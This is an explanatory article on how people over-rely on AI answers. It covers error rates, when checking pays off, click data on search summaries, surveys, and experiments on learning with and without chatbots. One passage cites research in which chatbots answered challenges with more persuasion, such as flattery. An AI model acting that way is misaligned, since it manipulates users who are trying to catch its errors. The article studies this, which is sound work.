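A fall in "I don't know" answers isn't necessarily bad, since people also stop saying it after asking a good librarian. Participants may have expected the AI to be right because chatbots usually are, and the researchers didn't tell them it was set up to fail. It was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in those by Marcoccia and colleagues. Marcoccia's team also tried their questions on three stronger models, which all got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others.

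Both teams accept part of this objection. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational. Both teams deliberately made their AI unreliable, which let them distinguish deference from sensible delegation, but participants could not see how unreliable the AI was.

A simple rule helps to decide when a check is worthwhile. It pays if:

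**chance of an error × loss from the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check**

In a constructed example, the florist asks a chatbot to plan her deliveries. A mistake would add 60 minutes to her driving, and comparing the plan with her order book would catch 80% of mistakes. If 4% of plans contain a mistake, the check saves her 0.04 × 60 × 0.8 = 1.9 minutes on average. If 10% do, it saves her 4.8 minutes. A three-minute check would be worth doing only at the higher rate.

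Large losses can justify a check even when errors are rare. If a payload figure had a 1% chance of being wrong and an error would cost her £5,000, a check that catches 80% of errors would be worth £40, far more than it costs to look at the manufacturer's data sheet.

The rule assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss and that checking never leads the user to reject a correct answer. It also leaves out anything she learns by checking, and she may underestimate a loss that someone else will bear. She should use the chance that this particular answer is wrong, which may be very different from the chatbot's average error rate.

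### How often current AI is wrong

Published error rates vary from about 1% to more than 50%, depending on the questions, the model and what counts as an error. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try.

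The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models would do this for 85.8% of the groups on average. If errors happened at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would do it for only about 61% of the groups. The estimate is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.

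These aren't everyday error rates. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and the models could not search the web or run code. But the pattern of errors makes it hard to guess when to check:

- **Success on a similar question is weak reassurance.** When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four variants and got the others right every time.
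- **People's sense of difficulty can mislead them.** Models almost always solved logic questions that people often got wrong, but did worse at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy.
- **Many errors are small.** In about 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, so it may not have looked strange.

The AI startup Oumi analyzed Google's AI summaries for the *New York Times*, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The Decoder reports that 9% of the summaries were wrong in the second round of tests, after Google had upgraded to its Gemini 3 model. Google says the study has "serious holes", and the company has since released Gemini 4.

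The error rate also depends on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, an older model, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The 0.8% figure is more useful to a florist who needs a single fact, but the 5.8% figure is more useful if the florist wants to send a whole letter.

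Chatbots can do much worse on specialist subjects. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed 57% of the financial questions in one test. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic" in a test of five chatbots on medical questions. The tests used different questions and standards, so they don't show that chatbots are worse at finance than at medicine.

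The table applies the florist's rule to these rates, again with a loss of 60 minutes and a check that catches 80% of errors.

| Test | Error rate | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Aigazine: claims by GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 0.4 minutes |
| Kelly and colleagues: five best models, single try | 2% to 4% | 1.0 to 1.9 minutes |
| Aigazine: GPT-5.2 responses with a major error | 5.8% | 2.8 minutes |
| The Decoder: Google's AI summaries | 9% | 4.3 minutes |
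| Houston: medical answers | 20% | 9.6 minutes |
| Randall: financial questions | 57% | 27.4 minutes |

With the same loss and the same check, a check would be worth 24 minutes at the 50% error rate in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Checking was therefore far more valuable for their participants than it usually is with a current chatbot, but they had no way to know this at the start.

Chatbots that are right about most things can also make mistakes that are easy to miss. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analyzed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but some gave outdated information as current or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

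Models can reduce their errors by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two older models that got almost the same share of SimpleQA questions right, 22% and 24%. The first declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second declined 1% and got 75% wrong. A person using the second model would almost never see an "I don't know" that might prompt them to say it too.

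### Which findings survive the objection?

People who gain nothing from a correct answer and have no reason to suspect the AI may sensibly not bother to check. This objection explains much of what people did. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected more wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and feedback revealed mistakes, as we would expect if they check when it is worth the effort.

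It also means the 79.8% in the first experiment doesn't show how often people would follow a wrong answer from a chatbot that is nearly always right. They might follow it even more often. In automation research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people examined a system's output less closely as they came to trust it. A more accurate chatbot would make fewer errors, but people might catch a smaller share of them. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether a mostly correct AI reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

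The loss of correct answers is weaker evidence of poor judgement, because people were unsure about the film details and it can be reasonable to give up a doubtful memory for advice from a source that is usually right. But according to Marcoccia and colleagues, people tend to give human advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. Their participants deferred to the AI much more than that.

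The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, because people use their confidence to decide when to check. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. The average was 82 with AI and 78 without, and it was about the same whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Feeling surer after consulting a good adviser is reasonable, but someone who feels just as sure when the advice is wrong will underestimate the chance of an error and check too little, even if they follow the rule perfectly.

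Wharton Executive Education (2026) concludes that AI appears to suppress the feeling that something is wrong. The confidence ratings suggest that the AI weakened this feeling without removing it, since each 10-point rise in confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of being correct.

The results with pay and feedback also remain partly valid. These participants could discover that the AI was often wrong and could check a puzzle in seconds, but they still followed most of the wrong answers they received. They had little time to learn over seven puzzles, so a longer experiment might have shown more improvement.

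### Remedies that researchers have tested

A good remedy for overreliance on AI makes people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separately counts how often people follow or override correct advice and how often they follow or override wrong advice. Without these separate counts, a warning that makes people ignore all the AI's advice could look like a success. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that writers relied less on an AI when they were told about values it might have, though relying less isn't always better.

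Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or delay the AI's answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced overreliance, and the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also finds positive effects. Someone who has already written "50p" will notice a conflict when the chatbot answers "£1". But people have to make this effort every time, even when the AI is right. In the florist's example with a 4% error rate, planning her own route for five minutes would take more time than it saved.

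**Explanations.** An AI's explanations of its answers do not reliably help people catch its errors. *Framing an AI with Values* cites several studies in which explanations alone did not reduce overreliance, and others in which they increased it by raising trust. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, and most people still followed them. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that showing reasoning in steps can make an AI seem more authoritative, even though the steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. They want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, which goes too far for tasks like the vase puzzle, where a person can test each step. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations helped only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI.

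**Sources.** Links should help for the same reason, because they make answers easier to check, but only if the linked page contains the fact. The Decoder reports that, with Gemini 3, the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers in Google's AI summaries, up from 37% with the previous model.

**Visible inconsistencies.** People are more likely to check if they can see that something is wrong, as they did when Spatharioti and colleagues colored doubtful figures. Asking the same question in several new conversations can also reveal disagreement. But in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Repeating those questions would produce the same wrong verdict each time and could make a person more confident in it.

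Arguing with the chatbot may be a worse check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes research in which the AI used more persuasion techniques, such as flattery, the more people challenged answers they thought were wrong. The chatbot's expressions of doubt aren't a dependable warning either. Kelly and colleagues found them in 39% of the failures they examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They did not count expressions of doubt in correct answers, so it is unclear whether a doubtful answer is more likely to be wrong.

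**Declining to advise.** An AI could also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to withheld advice in a series of personal finance decisions. One group's AI advised on every decision, while the other's withheld advice on some decisions chosen at random. People who considered themselves financially knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement. Those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

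All the advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. If the AI were sometimes wrong, the same rise in acceptance could lead confident people to follow more of its bad advice, unless the AI stayed silent in the right cases.

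## How often people check answers in everyday use

Researchers studying everyday use usually don't know which answers are wrong or who catches the errors, as they would in an experiment. They can ask people what they do, or look for signs of checking, such as clicks on sources, visits to other websites or messages questioning an answer. Each method misses many checks and counts some behavior that isn't checking.

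### Clicks from AI summaries

Checking is easiest to observe with AI summaries in search, because each one appears beside links that a person could open. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with AI summary | Page without |
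|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google doesn't show summaries at random, so pages with a summary also differ in other ways from pages without one. A summary appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types a full question may want a single fact and be less likely to click, with or without a summary.

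In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same data with a statistical model that accounted for the length and form of the query and each person's general tendency to click. People were still less likely to click a result when there was a summary. For a four-word query that isn't a question or a full phrase, their estimates imply that the odds of clicking were about 45% lower.

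People also varied widely in how likely they were to click. Someone one standard deviation above average in their tendency to click had about five times the average person's odds of clicking, a larger difference than the one associated with seeing a summary. Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim, because their model can't account for everything that leads Google to show a summary.

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group used Google as normal. More than 95% of people in the two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

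| Searches for which Google produced a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Google's summaries reduced clicks by about 38%. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. Over the two weeks, people whose summaries were hidden made about eight more visits to outside websites than people who saw them. When Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the summaries caused the difference.

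Summaries had this effect only when they appeared at the top of the page, as more than 80% of them did. But Google chose the position, so the searches with summaries further down the page may have been of a different kind. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer, and people may behave differently on a phone.

The two studies found a similar proportional drop in clicks but very different levels of clicking. Pew's method probably missed some clicks. Its researchers repeated people's March searches in April and counted a click only if the next page the person had visited matched a link in the April results. If the results had changed, a real click could look like a visit to an unrelated site.

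### Why an unopened link doesn't mean an unchecked answer

With an ordinary search engine, people usually click on a result to find an answer rather than to check one. Suppose a florist searches for a van's payload. Without an AI summary, she opens the manufacturer's page, reads "600 kilograms" and stops. If a summary gives the same figure on the results page, she stops there. The summary saves her a click but doesn't make her check less, because she accepts the first figure she sees either way.

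In the second case, not clicking matters more because she doesn't see the source than because she misses a second opinion. On the manufacturer's page, she would know whose figure it is and could see whether it applies to her model. In the summary, a language model has selected the figure and may have taken it from the wrong page.

Many checks also involve no click. The florist may remember the payload from a brochure, or notice that two other results on the same page give the same number. If she phoned a dealer, Pew's data would show her search as ended, because Pew counted a session as over after five seconds outside the browser.

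A click doesn't necessarily mean someone is checking an answer, because people also open links to buy things, watch videos or read more about something they already believe. Not clicking was also common without AI summaries. When Agarwal and Sen hid them, 54% of the affected searches still led to no outside visit.

Participants in both groups were equally satisfied with Google and found information equally easy to find. This is some evidence that they didn't miss the pages they no longer opened, but people can be just as satisfied with a wrong answer. Whether they should have opened more links depends on what they were looking up, since checking is worthwhile only when the likely harm from an error outweighs the effort.

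### Whether the cited pages support the summary

Opening a source helps only if the source contains the claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) measured how often sources do in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 summaries that appeared. They then used a language model to split the summaries into single claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages, which produced verdicts on 98,020 claims.

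| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | A director won his first Oscar, as a cited page reports |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The end time of a ceremony, which the pages only imply |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | A film's release year, given as both 2023 and 2024 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the pages describe a loop around it |
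| Not mentioned | 7.0% | A site sells tickets for a festival, but no cited page names it |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the labels seem reliable. The 11.0% is still probably too high, mainly because the researchers could not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it.

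Xu and colleagues measured whether a reader could confirm a claim from the links, not whether the claim was correct. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the festival tickets may well be on sale at that site even if none of the linked pages mentions it.

Most summaries contain about a dozen claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims can leave many summaries with at least one. Only 42% of the summaries had support for every claim. Oumi's test, which counted whole answers instead of claims, gave a similar impression.

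These results suggest that opening cited links is a less useful check than it might seem. The median summary cited eight pages, so someone who wants to confirm one sentence may have to open several. If none of the pages mentions the claim, reading all eight won't show whether it's true. But when a cited page contradicts the summary, opening it could reveal a mistake that readers can't see from the summary alone.

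The rates may differ for ordinary searches, because about half of the trending searches were about sports and few were about things like a van's payload. In health summaries, 94.8% of claims were supported, which was better than average.

### Web pages before and after a chatbot

Researchers can look at which other websites people visit around the time they use a standalone chatbot. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the AI-search company Scrunch AI, found that about a third of chatbot sessions in their browsing panel involved no other web activity. To see whether that was unusual, they applied the same method to the same people's search sessions, excluding any that included a chatbot.

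For the average user, 34.1% of chatbot sessions stood alone, compared with 19.5% of search sessions. Among people who had both kinds of session, the average difference was 13.0 percentage points. Some difference is expected because a chatbot offers an answer, while a search engine mostly offers links to other pages, and a search session stands alone only if the person opens no page at all.

The order of the visits also differed. The table shows the share of sessions in which people viewed content pages (pages other than search engines and chatbots).

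| Type of session | Content pages before | Content pages after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 45.5% | 38.9% |
| Search engine | 46.7% | 60.2% |

People visited web pages more often after a search than before it, but more often before using a chatbot than afterward. This pattern held in both countries and for each broad type of website, and it recurred the following month.

Earlier reading can make later checking unnecessary. If the florist has read three owners' reviews before she asks a chatbot about a van's range, she can recognize a figure that is far too high without opening another page. But the same browsing record could come from someone who found the reviews confusing, gave up and accepted the chatbot's answer. The browsing data don't include the text of the conversations, so researchers can't tell these two cases apart.

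Iannelli and Ai point out that people choose which questions to take to which tool, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots keep people from visiting websites. They also note that a session with no web activity may mean either that the chatbot resolved the question or that the person gave up, and that someone who visits a website afterwards may be verifying the answer or moving on to something else.

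The headline figure also depends on the 30-minute gap that Iannelli and Ai used to separate sessions. If every session counts equally, the share of chatbot sessions that stand alone falls from 46.9% with a 15-minute gap to 29.2% with a 60-minute gap. In about half of the sessions that stood alone, the person went back to the web within six hours, perhaps to check the answer or for an unrelated reason such as reading the news.

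The share was 50.9% in the United States and 20.7% in Great Britain, a wider gap than the one between chatbots and search engines. This seems more likely to reflect differences in the panels, the chatbots people used or the tasks they used them for than Americans being that much less inclined to look things up. Any of those differences could also affect the comparison with search. The company doesn't disclose how many people were in the panel.

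### Checks people make in the conversation

Some people question an answer in the chat itself. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used a language model to record which of 11 behaviors, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact, appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week on Claude's website. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

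| What the person did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

When people wanted a finished product, they gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to question the result. One possible reason is that polished work looks as if it needs no checking. A florist who receives a neatly formatted delivery plan, for example, may assume that the stops are in a sensible order.

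But the most important checks of an artifact often happen outside the chat. If Claude writes a program to print order labels, the florist can test it by printing one. She can open a new web page on her phone or show a letter to her brother. None of this appears in the conversation unless she reports a problem. Testing a program may also be a better check than asking Claude whether the code is right.

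The tasks also differ. A birthday card or a page layout contains few facts to verify, so even careful people would probably do less fact-checking. To separate this from the effect of a polished appearance, researchers would have to give people the same content both as plain text and as a finished document.

Anthropic also found that people were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined the work as in those where they did not. It sensibly advises people to treat the first response as a starting point, but the comparison is weak evidence that refining work makes people more critical. Longer conversations give people more chances to question the reasoning, and a difficult task can lead to both more revision and more doubt. People can also refine work without checking it, for example by asking for a shorter letter.

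The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out people who asked one question, read the answer and left. How often those people check answers would be the most useful thing to know. The Index also covers only Claude users, who Anthropic says are likely to be early adopters comfortable with AI.

### What workers report about checking

Surveys can cover checks that leave no record. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks, about three each. For each task, they said whether they had done any critical thinking and rated how much effort various kinds of thinking had taken compared with working without AI.

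Workers said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. That figure doesn't show how often they checked what AI gave them, because the researchers also counted setting a clear goal and improving a prompt as critical thinking. One teacher, for example, noticed that an AI-generated picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers, and asked for them. Workers who answered no might still have done some checking, such as reading through a short email, without thinking of it as critical thinking.

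The written answers give a better idea of how people check. Of the 319 participants, 125 described testing the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran without errors. Applying their own judgement, for instance about whether advice would work in their job, was described by 77, and some people described both. Only 23 described opening the sources the AI cited. The true numbers are probably higher, since these counts include only what people chose to mention. Even so, the counts suggest that a study of clicks would miss most of the checking these workers do.

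In a survey, people reported critical thinking less often when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more often when they were confident in their own ability. Microsoft Research adds in its summary of the survey that people may review output more carefully when more is at stake.

A much larger survey, which has produced more alarming headlines, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). According to the full report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it.

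The question was how often they had done this. The report's 66% combines the 42% who answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often" with the about 24% who answered "rarely". The other 34% answered "never". Someone who once accepted a suggested subject line without thinking about it would be counted in the 66%.

The same employees also answered questions about good habits, such as verifying AI output before using it and considering a tool's limitations. On average, about half reported doing these things most of the time or always, and 4% to 7% said they never did, depending on the habit. The two sets of answers are compatible, because a person who checks nine outputs out of ten checks most of the time but has also relied on AI without checking.

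In addition, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. They could report only mistakes that someone had eventually discovered, so the figure leaves out unnoticed mistakes and partly reflects checking that came too late.

The answers in this survey also cover more than chatbots. Among employees who used AI for work, 73% used general tools such as ChatGPT and 45% used voice assistants such as Siri.

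### Why the surveys can't show that AI reduced checking

People don't reliably report how often they check answers. They may forget a quick comparison with something they already knew, and they can't easily recall the times when checking didn't occur to them. They may also want to appear careful. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suspect that their survey understates careless use for this reason, even though it was anonymous.

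Even perfectly accurate survey answers would lack a baseline. If 42% of employees at least sometimes rely on AI output without evaluating it, that may be more or less than the share who used to rely on the first search result, or on a colleague's spreadsheet, without evaluating it. Lee and colleagues did ask people to compare their effort with and without AI, but people made the comparison from memory or imagination. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean less checking, because AI can make it quicker to find the material needed for a check.

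Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a survey of 666 people, found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking than people who used them less. A greater tendency to offload mental work statistically accounted for at least part of this link. Younger participants depended more on AI and scored lower, so age may explain some of the correlation.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, found a similar result among 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported that they reflected less, felt less need to understand the material and thought less critically. The researchers assumed that trust leads to routine use, which then weakens these habits. Their statistical model estimates how strong those links are if the assumption is right, but a single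 survey can't establish that order.

If AI users check their sources less than other people do, that habit could just as easily have come before they started using AI. Suppose that before chatbots existed, 50 of 100 workers always checked their sources and the other 50 never did. If only those who never checked start using AI, a survey will show that AI users check less, although nobody's checking habits have changed.

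Experience can also produce the link that Lee and colleagues found between confidence and checking. A bookkeeper who has checked an AI's invoice summaries 200 times and found no errors will be confident in the AI and may then check less. Her confidence comes from checking, and checking less may be reasonable as long as the AI and the kind of invoices stay the same.

Pressure at work could affect both AI use and checking. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. A tight deadline might lead a worker both to use AI and to skip the checks. If so, the worker would be just as rushed without AI, and perhaps just as likely to copy a figure from the first web page they found.

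Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids these problems because chance determined who saw the AI summaries. It shows that AI can change what people do in their own browsers, on questions they chose themselves. But it measured only what people clicked. To measure checking, it would also have had to record which summaries were wrong, and ask people afterwards what they believed and how they had made sure.

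## What people can do after the AI is taken away

The work people produce with an AI is a poor guide to what they have learned, because the AI may have done most of it. Researchers can instead take the AI away and test them. In a typical experiment, one group practices or studies with an AI and another without it, and then everyone takes the same test unaided.

A poor result on the unaided test can mean several things. Suppose a florist has to work out her sales tax while her chatbot is offline. If the chatbot has done it since she opened the shop, she may never have learned how. If she knows how but gives up after two minutes, she may have lost some persistence. If she did the calculation herself for ten years, left it to a chatbot for a year and now gets it wrong, an established skill has declined.

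Researchers can show that people learned less with AI by comparing them with people who studied without it. To show that a skill declined, they also need to know how good people were beforehand and whether they would have got worse without AI. Most experiments so far measure learning, so they can't show that people lost a skill they already had.

### Ten minutes of fractions or reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, participants solved increasingly hard fraction problems, up to ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

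AI access ended without warning after 11 or 12 problems, and everyone had three more to solve alone. The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test, and AI access ended after five. People could skip any question.

| Final three questions | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
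| Experiment 1: fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

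The evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker. In the second experiment, the difference in how often participants skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. Participants also earned the same amount however many problems they solved, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. People who skip a fraction problem in an online study may still persist with a task that matters to them, such as their own tax return.

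The people who worked without AI probably did better afterward because they had just practiced. They had worked through a series of similar problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many people in the AI group had only copied answers. Ten minutes with a chatbot could hardly have made adults forget arithmetic they learned at school, but suddenly losing the AI may also have discouraged the AI group.

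Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, so their own work feels slower, and that they have fewer chances to discover what they can do alone. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test them or measure how long the effect lasted.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) tested what students remembered weeks after an assignment. At a Brazilian university, 120 business students had two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation. Barcaui randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT and the other half to work without AI. About 45 days later, 85 of the students returned and took a surprise test.

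Those who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for those who had not, a difference of about two questions out of 20. They had also spent less time on the work, an average of 3.2 hours instead of 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so part of the harm may have come from spending less time on the work.

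Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but that group could equally have learned less in the first place. The students took no test right after studying, and the paper's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%. The later test also covered all the topics, although each student had prepared a presentation on only one.

Nobody monitored whether students in the other group secretly used AI. If some did, and AI use does impair memory, the true difference would be larger than the one Barcaui found.

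### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half of the computer labs allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account, which about two-thirds of the students in those labs used. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay.

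| Correct answers | AI forbidden | Gain from allowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 56.3% | 6.7 points |
| One week later | 49.5% | 5.1 points |

Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the group without AI. That is only about a third of a question on the five-question test and half a question on the ten-question test. Students who had been allowed AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the gain on that test.

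Students who had been allowed to use AI in the first session wrote clearer and more relevant essays without it a week later than students who had not. Their essays were also slightly better overall, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflicting results:

- **Time.** Both groups at Middlebury studied for about 33 minutes. Those allowed AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. In Brazil, students could use ChatGPT to finish early, and they did.
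- **The reason to learn.** The Middlebury students knew that a test would follow the study period, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. The Brazilian students had to give an ungraded presentation, which they could prepare without learning much.

A fixed amount of time can't be the whole explanation. Stadler and colleagues also gave their students the same 20 minutes, and those with ChatGPT gave fewer relevant reasons. But those students could use only ChatGPT, while the Middlebury students could use it alongside the web, an encyclopedia and an introductory text. People may well learn more when they use AI alongside other sources than when they use it instead of them.

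Contractor and Reyes point out that their result is about learning per minute, and that students outside a laboratory often use AI to save time. A student could therefore learn more per minute with AI but less from an assignment. The lowest-achieving quarter of students also gained very little, so AI may widen differences between students even if it helps on average.

Contractor and Reyes compared this result with 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments and calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of the experiments tested AI that researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average doesn't show how ordinary chatbots affect students. People tended to do better after using AI that coached them and worse after using AI that could do the practice for them.

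### Hints, explanations and finished answers

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that the kind of help AI gives matters. In this field experiment, about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it.

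The version with hints largely removed this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). The researchers chose which students got which tutor, so the difference can't come from keener students preferring hints. But the students with hints only did about as well on the exam as those who had practiced alone, which isn't evidence that the hints taught them more than practicing alone did.

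Adults learning a skill for work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used, with or without an AI assistant, and then gave them a quiz. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though some summaries describe the AI group's score as 17% lower.

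Programmers with the AI finished in about 23 minutes and those without it in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. So the AI group learned less without clearly saving time. The gap in learning was largest on questions about debugging, which is finding out why code fails. The Decoder reports that the group without AI ran into more errors, and fixing them apparently helped these programmers understand how the library worked.

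Some people with the AI still learned well. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and found that people who asked about concepts or requested explanations kept more of the learning, while those who delegated the coding lost most. Similar patterns appear in other experiments:

| Experiment | Use that went with better unaided results | Use that went with worse ones |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Asking about concepts | Delegating the coding |
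| Liu and colleagues, experiment 2 | Asking for hints (76% solved) | Asking for answers (65% solved) |
| Contractor and Reyes | Asking for explanations | Having the AI draft the essay |

These patterns are weaker evidence than the comparison of tutors in Turkey because people chose how to use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review that sorts studies by what researchers randomized, makes this point about Shen and Tamkin's results.

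In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems. People who had no access solved 77%, although they had not used AI either. The people who chose not to use the AI had probably been trying harder all along. Those who asked for hints may also have been more motivated than those who asked for answers, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

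In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had the AI do the writing produced much better essays in the first session, but this advantage had vanished a week later. Their test scores at that point were still slightly higher than those of students without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results are less alarming than those for the Turkish students, perhaps because the essay was only part of the Middlebury students' work and they still had to prepare for a test.

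Two other experiments had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. They may have asked because they found the puzzles harder, so this too is only a correlation.

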